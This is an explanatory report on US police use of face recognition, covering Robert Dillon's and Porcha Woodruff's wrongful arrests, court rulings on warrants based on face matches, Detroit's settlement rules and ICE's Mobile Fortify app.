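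The same calculation can include the manager's remark about a regular customer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that if the suspect from 300 miles away is guilty, a witness would mistake him for a regular 10% of the time. If he is innocent, a witness would describe the real culprit as a regular 50% of the time. Of the 100 suspects whom witnesses picked, 6 guilty and 20 innocent ones would then be cases where the witness made such a remark. The remark would lower the probability of guilt from 60% to 23% (6 of 26), well below what it was before the lineup.

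### From a lead to a warrant

The case file has no entries between 19 January and 31 July 2024, when O'Connell sent a warrant request to the State Attorney's Office, the local prosecutor. A judge signed the warrant the next day. To issue one, a judge must find probable cause, the level of evidence the US Constitution requires for an arrest or a warrant.

The application repeated the 93% figure and added that the manager had picked "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology". A reader could easily take this as two separate sources agreeing. According to the complaint, the application left out Dillon's denial and scar, the plate search, the distance to his home, the manager's remark about a regular and the quality of the pictures. It also described the lineup as "sequential", although the manager had also seen all six photographs side by side.

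The ACLU argues that no reasonable judge would have found probable cause if the application had included the missing facts, and that O'Connell omitted them deliberately or recklessly. O'Connell's state of mind is harder to establish than the omission itself, and it matters because US courts do not hold officers liable for every mistaken arrest that follows a face match.

A deputy from another county arrested Dillon at home on 26 August. When Dillon protested, the deputy replied, "This isn't our investigation, it's all Jacksonville." Dillon spent the night in custody and had to raise $1,500 and pledge the title to his truck to get out. He then paid a defence lawyer several thousand dollars and could not work for about a month. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, but it took him almost a year to have the arrest removed from his record.

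The face search largely determined whom police investigated, because nothing else connected Dillon to the case. Its effect on how O'Connell weighed the later evidence is less certain. His confidence on the phone and his alleged treatment of the contrary evidence fit automation bias, but some detectives also cling to a suspect named in an anonymous tip.

### The agencies' answers

Dillon first sued the city of Jacksonville Beach, O'Connell, Walters and the sheriffs of Jacksonville and Pinellas County. The Jacksonville Beach police declined to comment on the lawsuit, but had said earlier that they submit all warrant requests to the State Attorney's Office, and that it alone decides whether to proceed. The office had the formal power to stop the case, but prosecutors depend on what the investigating officer tells them.

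The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office also declined to comment on the lawsuit, according to WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026). Sheriff T.K. Waters has said he would probably throw someone out of his office for offering a face recognition hit as probable cause. The ACLU cites this remark against him because it suggests that the office knew the limits of a match but did not require staff to explain them to other departments.

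The Pinellas sheriff's office rejected the claim that it failed to train officers. It told ABC News that face search results "are never 'matches'" and that police must establish probable cause by independent means (Hipos and Yu, 2026, *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology led to wrongful*). It said liability rested solely with any officer who relied only on a face search.

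O'Connell also had the lineup, so that answer is incomplete. The Jacksonville Beach department's written policy called face search results "strictly investigative leads" and required officers to act on the department's own identification, not solely on the software. But according to the complaint, the policy did not explain what counted as independent evidence, so an officer could believe that a lineup qualified. Detroit and Indiana have removed this ambiguity by forbidding arrests based only on a match followed by a photo lineup.

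The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had already faced this problem in 2015, when one of its analysts sent officers a photograph of Willie Allen Lynch. The software had given the match a low score, but the officers arrested Lynch over a $50 crack cocaine deal. The analyst later testified that she did not understand how the algorithm worked, and detectives said they had not received photographs of the other possible matches. Lynch maintained that the match was wrong.

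In March 2026, well over a year after prosecutors had dropped Dillon's case, the office also arrested Jalil Richardson, of Charlotte, North Carolina, for car theft. The complaint says he was at work 400 miles away when the car was stolen. Staff had called the search result an "85% match", and their only further step was to show the victim a photo lineup, from which the victim picked Richardson. He lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children. The complaint says he spent nearly three months in jail, while Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (2026) reports more than 50 days.

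By July 2026 Dillon's lawyers had amended the complaint, but the court had not ruled on his claims.

### How many wrongful arrests?

In June 2026 the ACLU counted 15 publicly known cases of US police wrongfully arresting someone after relying on a face search. The July complaint names 14 of the people arrested, including Dillon and Richardson. The fifteenth case is probably from Nevada, which is on the ACLU's list of states but has no case in the complaint. Dillon's attorneys put the figure at more than two dozen since 2019, according to *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO after AI facial recognition* (Minor, 2026). The ACLU's figure is easier to check because the complaint gives names and dates.

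These cases became public through lawsuits and news reports, sometimes years after the arrests. Maryland police had Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma resident, arrested in June 2021, but her case became public only in April 2026. The number of known cases can therefore rise even if wrongful arrests are not increasing, and some recent cases are probably still unknown.

A case usually enters the count only if the person learns that police used a face search and then finds an interested lawyer or reporter. According to Biometric Update, the Washington Post had earlier obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations that used face recognition and found that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about it. An innocent person who pleaded guilty without knowing about the search would probably not be counted.

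The count also cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many arrests have followed a face search. It is more useful as evidence of how the known mistakes happened. In more than half of the 15 cases, a witness picked the wrong person from a photo lineup. In others, such as those of Nijeer Parks in New Jersey and Alonzo Sawyer in Maryland, an officer looked at the pictures and confirmed the false match.

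Several of the suspects lived far from the crime. In July 2025, police in Fargo, North Dakota, had Angela Lipps arrested in Tennessee, where she lived. Georgia police arrested Randal Quran Reid on a warrant from Louisiana, a state he had never visited. A large gallery makes such false matches more likely because it contains lookalikes from far away whom a local search would not find. Distance is a good reason to look for evidence that the suspect made the trip, though it does not prove innocence.

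Tests have found that false matches are more common for people of colour, women, older people and young people, according to the ACLU. Dillon is white, so these differences cannot fully explain wrongful arrests.

### The Washington Post's review of police records

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) looked beyond the known mistakes to how police departments handle matches. Of the 75 departments its reporters identified as using face recognition, 40 shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. Records from 17 of those departments had too little detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the matches. According to Biometric Update, the reporters found that 15 of the other 23 departments, across 12 states, had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime.

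In most of these cases, police also failed to gather basic information such as alibis, and they ignored evidence that contradicted the match (Fortune, 2025). The Post knew of eight wrongful arrests at the time. Newser's *A Growing Problem* (2025) reports that the Post warned these were "probably a small sample of the problem", because most departments do not have to disclose their use of the software.

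Fifteen of the 23 departments went from a match to an arrest without independent evidence, so Jacksonville Beach was not unusual in doing this. The figure counts departments, and a department may have handled most of its cases properly, so it does not show that two-thirds of arrests after a match lack such evidence. It also does not show that everyone arrested this way was innocent. The departments that withheld records or kept vague ones might have done better or worse.

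### The police case for face search

Police can reasonably want face search. In late November 2023 O'Connell had footage of a man's face but no name, and his searches of booking photographs and the sex offender register had failed. A face search can supply a name, and if detectives then find independent evidence, they may solve a crime they would otherwise have abandoned. A detective looking through mugshots can also settle on an innocent lookalike, but face search covers millions of photographs, which makes both a correct match and a convincing false one easier to find.

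Ann Liebschutz, a government affairs specialist whom Minor interviewed, said that investigators can avoid mistaken arrests by taking proper care before seeking a warrant. She expects fewer such arrests as agencies become more diligent. Dillon's case supports her first claim, since O'Connell had several ways to check the match and the plate search took only three days. The Post's review gives less reason to expect that departments will routinely make such checks.

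Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that 263 local police departments were using FACES in mid-2022. Such widespread use shows that police find the tool helpful, but not how many crimes it solves. The Florida agencies' press statements about Dillon's lawsuit include no figures on solved crimes.

To settle the question, departments would need to count the cases in which independent evidence later confirmed the match and detectives had no other way to identify the suspect. Counting every arrest made after a match would not be enough, because Dillon's arrest would count as a success. Departments would also need to record how they checked each match, but 17 of the 40 that gave records to the Post could not show how they did this.

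## Two court rulings on arrests after a face match: Woodruff and Osorio

No court has yet ruled on Robert Dillon's claims, but two federal judges have ruled on similar claims by innocent people whose names police had found through a face search. In August 2025 a judge in Michigan rejected Porcha Woodruff's lawsuit against the Detroit detective who had obtained a warrant for her arrest. In November 2026 a judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio continue his lawsuit against a detective in the city of Florence. The same federal appeals court reviews rulings from both states' federal courts, so both judges must follow its precedents, but neither has to follow the other's ruling.

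### What a wrongly arrested person must prove

US law lets people sue officials who violate their constitutional rights, but being innocent is not enough to win a suit over an arrest. The court asks whether the officer had probable cause, which requires more than mere suspicion but much less than proof, so police can lawfully arrest an innocent person.

A warrant makes the claim harder, because a judge or magistrate has already found probable cause and the officer can normally rely on that finding as a complete defence. To overcome this defence, the person arrested must show that the officer included something false in the warrant application, or left something out, either knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. A merely careless omission is not enough. The false or missing information must also have mattered, which the court decides by asking whether the application would still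 establish probable cause with the false statements removed and the missing facts added.

The court also asks whether the right was clearly established when the officer acted. If it was not, qualified immunity protects the officer from paying damages, even for an arrest that violated the Constitution. This rule is meant to give officials fair warning, which usually means an earlier decision on similar facts.

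Whether an officer gets immunity depends heavily on how broadly the judge describes the right. Courts settled long ago that police may not arrest people without probable cause, but whether police may arrest someone on a face match and a lineup pick is a much newer question. An officer is therefore more likely to get immunity if the judge describes the right in those narrower terms. A court can also grant immunity without deciding whether the arrest was lawful, so officers in later cases have no clearer warning.

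### The evidence against Porcha Woodruff

In *Woodruff v. Oliver* (2025), Judge Judith Levy of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes the investigation. On 29 January 2023, Laurence Walker told Detroit police that a man had taken his car at gunpoint. Walker had spent part of that day with a woman he did not know. She got into another vehicle just before the robber stepped out of it. The next day, a woman returned Walker's stolen phone to a gas station. Detective LaShauntia Oliver watched the station's footage, thought the woman fitted Walker's description and requested a face search.

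The search on 2 February produced 73 candidates. An investigator chose Woodruff, an analyst reviewed the choice and a manager confirmed it. The court received no evidence of how the investigator ruled out the other 72. The probe image was a still from a security camera in which the woman's hat hid her forehead, eyebrows and hairline.

Police also found the stolen car that day and arrested its driver, Daniel White. When officers showed White a picture of the woman, he called her Trinidad and said they were friends on Facebook. Walker gave the same name. So police had a name other than Woodruff's and a promising way to find the woman who used it. Levy's account mentions no search of White's Facebook friends.

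On 3 February, Walker picked Woodruff from six photographs. He said he had spent several hours with the woman before the robbery. Oliver then read Woodruff's criminal record, which listed a tattoo on her upper right arm. Oliver had seen no tattoo on the woman in the footage, but did not mention this in the warrant application she wrote the next day. A police captain and a prosecutor approved the application, and a magistrate signed the warrant.

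Officers arrested Woodruff at home on 16 February. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and Oliver realised immediately on seeing her that she could not be the woman in the footage. By Oliver's account, she informed a superior, who told her to ask Woodruff briefly about her whereabouts. Oliver also tried to reach the prosecutor, and told the magistrate at Woodruff's first court hearing that police had the wrong person. The magistrate replied that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant.

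Oliver could have set the lead aside on her own authority twelve days earlier, but now she needed someone else's agreement to correct the mistake. Woodruff spent 10 hours in jail, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025), and then went to hospital with contractions. The court did not dismiss the charges until 7 March.

Oliver had meanwhile kept investigating Woodruff. On 18 February, the day after telling the prosecutor that Woodruff was not the suspect, she applied for a warrant to search Woodruff's phone records. She said she wanted to "clear her even more". The application did not mention the pregnancy or the tattoo. A judge signed it, but police never carried out the search.

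### Why the detective won

Levy granted Oliver summary judgment on 5 August 2025, which ends a claim before trial when no reasonable jury could find for the person suing. Woodruff had argued that Oliver could have discovered the pregnancy by driving 15 minutes to Woodruff's house. Levy answered that a warrant's validity depends on what is in the application, and that Woodruff had cited no law requiring a detective who knew of no evidence of innocence to investigate further. Oliver also could not have knowingly concealed a pregnancy she did not know about.

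The tattoo was a better argument, because Oliver had read about it before she wrote the application. Levy accepted that leaving it out may have been negligent, but held that it was neither reckless nor important enough to undo probable cause. The tattoo was a large rose, but the record contained no description of it, so as far as the court knew, it might have been small, faded or out of sight in the footage.

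This reasoning discourages detectives from checking further. A detective who visits the suspect and finds that she is heavily pregnant may be liable for hiding that fact, while one who stays at the office has no such fact to disclose. If Dillon's lawyers are right about what Scott O'Connell left out of his application, he is more exposed to liability than Oliver was, partly because he checked more.

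Levy called Woodruff's arrest and detention "troubling for many reasons". In a brief to the court, the ACLU (2024) had argued that an identification based solely on a face search result is inherently suggestive, because the software has already selected someone who looks like the culprit. If so, Walker's pick might not have supplied probable cause.

Woodruff's side told the court in April 2025 that it was not adopting this argument. Judges normally decide only the arguments the parties make, so Levy left the question open, but she spent several pages on the ACLU's evidence and indicated that she found it compelling. In a footnote, she wrote that Oliver would probably have had immunity anyway, since nobody had cited an earlier case from which Oliver could have known not to rely on face recognition in this way.

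Levy therefore held only that Woodruff's arguments had failed to show that police lacked probable cause, not that a face match followed by a lineup always provides it.

### The evidence against Alain Vizcay Osorio

Police in Florence, Kentucky, were looking for a man who had tried to cash a fraudulent cheque. A face search returned Osorio as a match, and Detective Ryan Kilmer obtained a warrant. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) dates the arrest to 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank when the man presented the cheque.

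Osorio is suing for false arrest and malicious prosecution, and accuses Kilmer of relying solely on the match. His lawyers say Florence police policy treats face recognition only as a source of leads and does not let officers identify a suspect from it alone. Breaking a department rule does not by itself violate the Constitution, but the rule could help Osorio show that Kilmer knew how little a match proved, and so was reckless if he let a magistrate think it proved more.

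On 6 November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the lawsuit. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He saw "good reason" to think Kilmer would not have got the warrant if he had "painted a full picture" of how he came to identify Osorio.

Kilmer denies wrongdoing and argued that Osorio failed to show a violation of clearly established law. Meredith refused him immunity at this stage, so the case continues.

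### How far the rulings conflict

The evidence in the two cases differed mainly in what police had besides the match. Oliver had a victim who had spent hours with the culprit and said he recognised Woodruff. On Osorio's account, Kilmer had nothing comparable. A judge can condemn an arrest based on a match alone without implying anything about an arrest based on a match and a later lineup. Meredith's word "uncorroborated" also leaves room for dispute, since another detective could show a witness six photographs and then say the match was corroborated.

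The lawsuits had also reached different stages. Levy ruled after witnesses had testified under oath and the parties had exchanged documents, so Woodruff needed evidence for each part of her claim. The judge in Osorio was deciding whether to dismiss the lawsuit at the outset, when judges generally assume that the alleged facts are true. Osorio can now try to prove his case, but Kilmer may still produce evidence that he checked the match, and he can ask for immunity again once the facts are clearer.

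The judges seem further apart on immunity. Levy found no earlier case about face recognition, while Meredith refused immunity even though such cases are still rare. One way to reconcile them is to compare the match with an anonymous tip. Courts have long held that an unverified tip is not enough for an arrest, so a detective who relied on an unverified match might have had fair warning. A detective with a lineup pick had less warning, because courts often accept an eyewitness's identification as probable cause. Levy's comment on immunity was also an aside on an argument she did not decide, so Meredith could refuse immunity without contradicting her ruling.

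The two rulings treat disclosure differently mainly because Woodruff and Osorio complained of different omissions. Woodruff listed the age of her lineup photograph, her tattoo and her pregnancy, none of which would have told the magistrate how police got her name. Had she made Osorio's argument, Levy would have had to consider a hypothetical application explaining that software had returned 73 faces from a still of a woman in a hat, and that an investigator had chosen one of them by an unknown method. A magistrate might still have signed it because of Walker's pick, but the decision would have been much closer.

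### Should a lineup protect the officer?

Oliver's lineup was better than the one in Dillon's case. Walker had spent hours with the culprit, whereas the restaurant manager had only seen a customer. A different detective chose the photographs, and the picture of Woodruff was not the one the software had matched. If courts ignored every lineup that followed a face search, police could never use the memory of a victim who knew the culprit's face.

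But none of these precautions kept a lookalike chosen by software out of the lineup, which was the main problem in Dillon's case too. Walker's memory may also have been unreliable, because he had been drinking with the woman, said he had "passed out", and suspected that she had drugged him.

A lineup after a face search should therefore count as some evidence, but it is a weak reason to protect an officer who did not tell the magistrate where the suspect's name came from. Disclosing the source would take a couple of sentences. It would not guarantee a good decision, since the magistrate may not know how much to discount the witness's identification, but it would let the magistrate ask. Detroit adopted its stricter rule on lineups only after Woodruff's arrest.

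### State v. Tolbert and the undisclosed match

Disclosure also matters when the match may be correct. On 14 February 2024, someone shot a man twice in the back as he walked home in Cleveland, Ohio. Street cameras recorded the shooting and showed the gunman near 403 East 152nd Street before and after it. Six days later, detectives watching a live camera saw a man leave the same area for a shop. His build, hairstyle, clothing and walk were similar to the gunman's.

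Detectives sent stills from the shop's cameras to the Northeast Ohio Regional Fusion Center, an intelligence office that uses Clearview AI's face recognition software. The office returned the name of Qeyeon Tolbert, and the detectives learned his parole address was an apartment at number 403. A judge issued a search warrant the same day. Officers found a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas jumpsuit in the apartment, and a grand jury charged Tolbert with aggravated murder and other crimes.

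In the warrant application, the lead detective wrote that police had "received an identification" through the Fusion Center. He did not mention face recognition or the disclaimer in the centre's report, which described such results as investigative leads and required detectives to verify them independently. Detectives compared the stills with other pictures of Tolbert, but that only checked the same resemblance again.

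The disclaimer contributed to the problem because it also said that police could not use the results in "any court filing", which gave the detective a reason to keep face recognition out of the application. He used the result anyway and left out information that would have helped the judge assess it. A department that lets officers use a match to obtain a warrant cannot sensibly forbid them to tell the judge about the match.

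In January 2025 the trial judge excluded everything police had found in the apartment. He compared the Fusion Center to an anonymous informant and said a warning about its reliability would have raised "a red flag". An Ohio appeals court reversed that decision in *State v. Tolbert* (Calabrese, 2025) because the trial judge had not found that the detective made a false statement knowingly or recklessly, and had not considered whether the rest of the application was enough to justify the search.

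Calabrese also told the trial court to consider an Ohio rule on hidden inferences. An officer may draw reasonable conclusions in a warrant application, but the judge must have a chance to test any significant one. A conclusion's significance depends on how directly it bears on probable cause and how complicated the reasoning behind it is. By Tolbert's account, the report had called him only a "likely match", so writing that police had received an identification required a large inference, and the judge could not have known from the application that anyone had made it.

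Even so, prosecutors can reasonably argue that they did not need the match. The detective also wrote that he had seen the suspect leave and re-enter number 403 by its front entrance. Tolbert answers that cameras on the night of the shooting showed the suspect using a different building, number 363, and that the application left this out too.

The dispute has since returned to the appeals court. In April 2026, the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) and other groups filed a brief for Tolbert, accusing the detective of having "scrubbed" the technology from his application, according to NACDL's summary in *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026). The appeal was still undecided in June 2026, according to Hoodline's *Cleveland Cops Go All In on Face Scans* (2026). If Tolbert wins, prosecutors will lose the evidence from the apartment, but the detective will not owe him any money. Qualified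 immunity protects officers only from claims for damages, so it does not stop a court from excluding evidence.

Police in Louisiana disclosed even less when they sought the arrest of Randal Quran Reid. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports that they attributed the identification to "a credible source" and never mentioned face recognition. The judge who signed Reid's warrant also signed warrants for two other people over the same theft, on the same basis. A judge who knew that software had suggested the names could have asked about the images, the other candidates and the checks police had made.

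People can challenge an identification only if they know about it, and a magistrate normally hears only from the police before signing a warrant. Fan (2025), in the *Minnesota Law Review*, therefore proposes both a stricter approach to probable cause and notice to defendants before trial when software has identified them.

### Who answered for the errors

At least eight people helped turn the search result into a warrant for Woodruff. Three handled the match, another detective prepared the lineup, and Oliver wrote the warrant application, which the captain, the prosecutor and the magistrate approved. Each could point to someone else's work. The face search staff had supplied only a lead, Oliver had Walker's pick from the lineup, and the three who approved the application had Oliver's account.

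The city left the case by agreement in November 2024, and Oliver was the only remaining defendant when Levy ruled. Oliver argued that she was not responsible because other officers had carried out the arrest. Levy rejected that argument because Oliver had led the investigation and written the application, but ruled for her on other grounds, ending all Woodruff's remaining claims. US law largely protects prosecutors and judges, who have the most power to stop a bad application, from damages for decisions to charge someone or sign a warrant.

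In 2023, an officer in Reno, Nevada, arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's face recognition system mistook him for a man the casino had banned, even though Killinger was carrying identification in his own name. The officer accepted responsibility. No magistrate had approved the arrest beforehand, so the decision was more clearly the officer's own. He also had the evidence against the match in front of him, whereas Oliver did not see Woodruff until after her arrest.

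Detective Kilmer is the defendant in Osorio's case. To hold a city liable when an officer violates someone's rights, the person suing must show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. Florence can cite a written policy that forbade what Kilmer allegedly did. That policy therefore strengthens the city's defense and weakens Kilmer's, even if the department never taught officers how to verify a match or checked that they did so.

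Software companies are even further from liability in these cases. Neither judge had to decide whether a vendor should be liable for a false match, and a vendor can argue that it supplied only a list of possible faces. That defence is fair if police receive the whole list with its limits explained, but weaker if the company presents one face with a high score and knows that officers treat it as an identification.

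## Two opposite policies on face matches: Detroit police and US immigration enforcement

Courts judge an officer's reliance on a face match after the arrest, but an agency can set rules in advance. Since 2024, Detroit police have needed independent evidence before arresting someone matched by a face search, or even showing that person's photograph to a witness. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports migrants inside the United States, has given its agents a phone app that identifies people by their faces. According to a member of Congress, ICE officials said an agent may trust the app's result over a birth certificate.

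### The arrest of Robert Williams

In 2018 someone stole watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Police had only blurry security pictures of the thief, and a face search returned Robert Williams as a possible match. Police then showed six photographs to a Shinola employee, who picked Williams. According to the local news site BridgeDetroit, the employee had not been present during the theft and knew the thief only from the security video. The lineup therefore repeated the software's comparison of pictures instead of testing a witness's memory.

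Officers arrested Williams at home in January 2020, in front of his wife and young daughters, and held him for 30 hours, Metro Times reports. He sued in 2021. His lawyers alleged that the detective misled the magistrate by omitting facts from the warrant application, and that the city had no face recognition policy when police ran the search, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*.

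Detroit's first policy, the Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (2019), took effect in September 2019. It defined a match as an investigative lead and required detectives to continue with a thorough investigation. Calling a match a lead was not enough to prevent Porcha Woodruff's arrest in 2023, which happened under that policy.

The city settled with Williams in June 2024 without admitting liability. It paid him $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*, and accepted detailed rules that a federal court can enforce for four years.

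### Detroit's rules, from the search to the courtroom

The agreement is attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). It keeps an earlier rule that police may run searches only to investigate certain violent crimes and the most serious home invasions, so the watch theft would not qualify. An examiner must reject a picture that is too poor to search, and a second examiner and a supervisor must approve any lead before the detective receives a name.

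The detective also receives a report that shows the original picture, any edited version and anything that makes the result less reliable, such as a hat or bad light. The report must state how many other photographs of the matched person the database holds. If the database holds six photographs of a man and the search picked out only one, he may resemble the culprit only from that angle or in that light.

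The strictest rules concern lineups. Before a witness sees any photographs, a supervisor must confirm that reliable evidence other than the match links the suspect to the crime. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls a lineup without such evidence "rigged". The witness must have seen the culprit in person, which would have ruled out the Shinola employee. The lineup cannot include the photograph that the software matched. An officer who does not know which person is the suspect must show the photographs one at a time, and nobody may tell the witness about the facial recognition search.

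Even a proper lineup does not justify an arrest if the only other evidence is a face match. A detective needs further independent evidence, such as DNA or phone records, and written approval from two commanders. Under these rules, Detective Oliver would have had to find other evidence against Woodruff before showing her picture to the robbery victim.

The rules still allow weak evidence. The approval form lists "witness statements" among the acceptable kinds, so a commander could accept a description of the culprit's height and clothing even if it matches thousands of people.

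Detroit detectives must attach the face search report to any request for a warrant against the person it names. Prosecutors must also receive the paperwork if they charge anyone after an investigation that used a face search. In Cleveland, the report detectives worked with included an instruction to keep the results out of court filings. Detroit's warrant requests go to the county prosecutor, however, and the agreement does not expressly require anyone to show the report to the magistrate or the defence. The ACLU expects defence lawyers to get it through the normal exchange of evidence.

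Detectives must also take training on how a search works, why poor pictures cause errors and how studies have found lower accuracy for people with darker skin. Breaking the face recognition rules counts as major misconduct, for which the stated penalty is dismissal. The city cannot weaken the protections until June 2028. But only the parties to the settlement can ask the court to enforce it, so someone police arrested in breach of the rules would have to bring a separate lawsuit and would face the same difficulties as Woodruff.

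Finally, the department had to audit every arrest and arrest warrant that followed a face search lead between February 2017 and August 2023. Auditors had to record whether police used a lineup and what independent evidence they had. If police had no independent evidence, the department had to tell the prosecutor. That disclosure could help people who pleaded guilty, which the ACLU lawyer Phil Mayor says defendants often feel pressure to do after a match and a lineup. The audit could also show how often Detroit detectives had relied on a match without independent evidence, which the national count of wrongful arrests cannot show. The department told BridgeDetroit in April 2026 that the audit was complete, but could not immediately supply a summary of the findings.

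### What the fall in searches shows

Detroit police made 102 face searches in 2023 and nine in 2025 (up to 28 December), a fall of 91%. The Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition & License Plate Readers* (2025) gives the figures for 2023 and 2024, and the department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) gives those for 2025. BridgeDetroit reports the 2020 figures.

| Year | Searches | Possible matches or leads | Share |
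|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 | about 69 | 60% |
| 2023 | 102 | 40 | 39% |
| 2024 | 27 | 15 | 56% |
| 2025 | 9 | 1 | 11% |

The settlement's rules can explain only part of the decrease, though the department attributes it to them. At the 2023 rate, detectives would have made about 42 searches in the first five months of 2024, before the city's police board approved the rules on 30 May. They made 27 in the whole year, so the decrease had already begun. The Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (2023) shows that the requirement for two commanders' approval dates from August 2023. Publicity about Woodruff's arrest may also have made detectives more cautious.

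Detectives could also have sent their searches to the Michigan State Police, who run them for local departments. Detroit says its figures include those searches. BridgeDetroit tried to check this, but the state police asked for $1,000 to produce the records.

Detectives now request far fewer matches, but the numbers don't measure whether a match influences detectives less once they have it, and with only one lead in 2025, there is almost nothing to study. Some detectives may think a match is hardly worth requesting if they must find independent evidence anyway. Others may have abandoned cases that a match would have helped them solve.

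BridgeDetroit lists three people whom Detroit police are known to have misidentified, most recently Woodruff. The department reports that no search broke its rules in 2025. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the safeguards work. If one lead in 20 ended in a wrongful arrest (an invented rate), the 40 possible matches of 2023 would produce two wrongful arrests on average, while the single lead of 2025 would probably produce none, even if detectives handled leads no better than before.

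Even less is known about how many cases face recognition has helped solve. The department told BridgeDetroit that it has no figures on how often the technology has led to an arrest or conviction, although its rules require an annual report that counts the cases in which it helped. The effect would not show up in the city's overall crime figures either, because there are too few searches. In one earlier year, they equalled only about 1% of violent crimes, according to BridgeDetroit's *What we know so far about Detroit's controversial use of facial recognition*.

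Ramis Wadood, an ACLU lawyer, welcomed the fall in searches but said there should be none. The state police argue that a ban would force examiners to compare pictures by hand, making investigations slower and more expensive. Detroit's figures are not enough to settle this disagreement without a record of what happened in cases where detectives searched and in similar cases where they did not.

### New Jersey and Maryland

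New Jersey has gone further than Detroit on disclosure. In *State v. Miles*, decided in June 2026, the state's Supreme Court unanimously held that prosecutors must give defendants information about face recognition used in an investigation (Knapp 2026, *New Jersey Supreme Court orders disclosure of police facial recognition use*).

New Jersey has been slower to regulate what police do with a match. In October 2026 a state Assembly committee held a hearing on A-759, a bill that would make the attorney general study the accuracy and use of police face recognition and recommend a statewide policy (Janoski 2026, *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software*). *License Plate Tracking and Police AI* (Migueis 2026) describes the use of matches in arrest warrants as one of the issues raised by that month's bills. But a study and recommendations would not by themselves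 stop an officer from seeking a warrant based on a match.

Maryland's law requires additional, independently obtained evidence. The ACLU of Maryland has asked the state police to specify that a lineup does not count as such evidence, a question that Jacksonville Beach's policy left open in Robert Dillon's case.

### ICE's phone app

Detroit forbids its officers to run face searches on mobile devices or to use them to assess immigration status. ICE agents use a mobile app, Mobile Fortify, to identify people and look up their immigration records. The app became publicly known in June 2025, when the news site 404 Media reported on leaked emails. One email included instructions for officers to use the app on people whose identity they did not know, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

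An agent photographs someone's face, and the app sends the picture to the Traveler Verification Service, which normally checks travellers entering and leaving the country. The service belongs to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the border agency that developed the app. If the service finds no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingers, and the app compares the prints with a biometric database of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees both agencies.

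The app can compare a face with pictures from passports, visa applications, airport cameras, border crossings and fast-track travel programmes. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that the government databases the app uses hold more than 1.2 billion face images, so false matches with lookalikes are a risk here too.

When the app finds a match, the agent may see a name, photograph, date of birth and nationality, along with possible citizenship status, a possible visa overstay and any deportation order. This list comes from *Mobile Fortify*, a February 2026 guide by the campaign group Just Futures Law. It is unclear whether the app displays these details for everyone it matches or only for people on a government "hotlist". If there is no match, the agent sees no further information. The lack of a match does not show that someone is in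 the country illegally, since a citizen may never have applied for a passport or crossed the border.

People cannot refuse a scan, and the government keeps the pictures for 15 years whether or not the person is a citizen, according to 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*.

### Bennie Thompson's account

Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told the committee's members or staff that an apparent match is a "definitive" determination of a person's status. By his account, an agent whose app contradicts someone's claim to be a citizen "may ignore evidence of American citizenship", even a birth certificate. Jay Stanley, an ACLU policy analyst, quotes the statement but adds "if true". Other campaigners have repeated the claim as ICE's own position, but they seem to rely on Thompson, so they do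 not corroborate it.

The government's documents neither confirm nor refute Thompson's account. When 404 Media asked about the app in October 2025, DHS replied that it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods". A 2023 DHS directive had barred officials from using a face match as the "sole basis" for enforcement. Illinois and Chicago allege in a lawsuit that the department withdrew the directive by February 2025, months before the app became public. If so, the directive would no longer prohibit the practice Thompson describes.

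An ICE privacy document from September 2025 covers a version of the app for local officers. Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement* reports that the document describes a tool to verify a person's identity and immigration status through face recognition. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, officers may use it to "investigate and determine" someone's status "if warranted". This supports Thompson's claim that ICE uses scans to decide someone's immigration status. But "investigate" suggests that an officer should do more than read the screen, and neither account of the document mentions ignoring a birth certificate.

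If Thompson's account is accurate, ICE policy allows what psychologists call automation bias. In Detroit, a detective who ignored contrary evidence would still need two commanders to approve the arrest. An ICE agent who did so on the street could say the agency had permitted it, and the officials who gave that permission would bear much of the responsibility. But Thompson said only that agents are allowed to ignore contrary evidence, and no published figures show how often they do.

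### Who someone is and what status they have

A match is evidence that the person in front of the agent is the person in a government record. It cannot show that the record is correct or up to date, or how immigration law applies to the person. For example, the app might correctly match a woman to the record of a visa that expired in 2015, but she may have become a citizen since then. To determine her status, the agent would need her later records and, in a difficult case, a lawyer to interpret them.

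A genuine birth certificate is strong evidence that the person it names is a citizen, but it usually has no photograph, so it does not prove that the holder is that person. An agent can reasonably check whose certificate it is. An agent who treats the face match as final skips that check and assumes that the government's records about the person are right.

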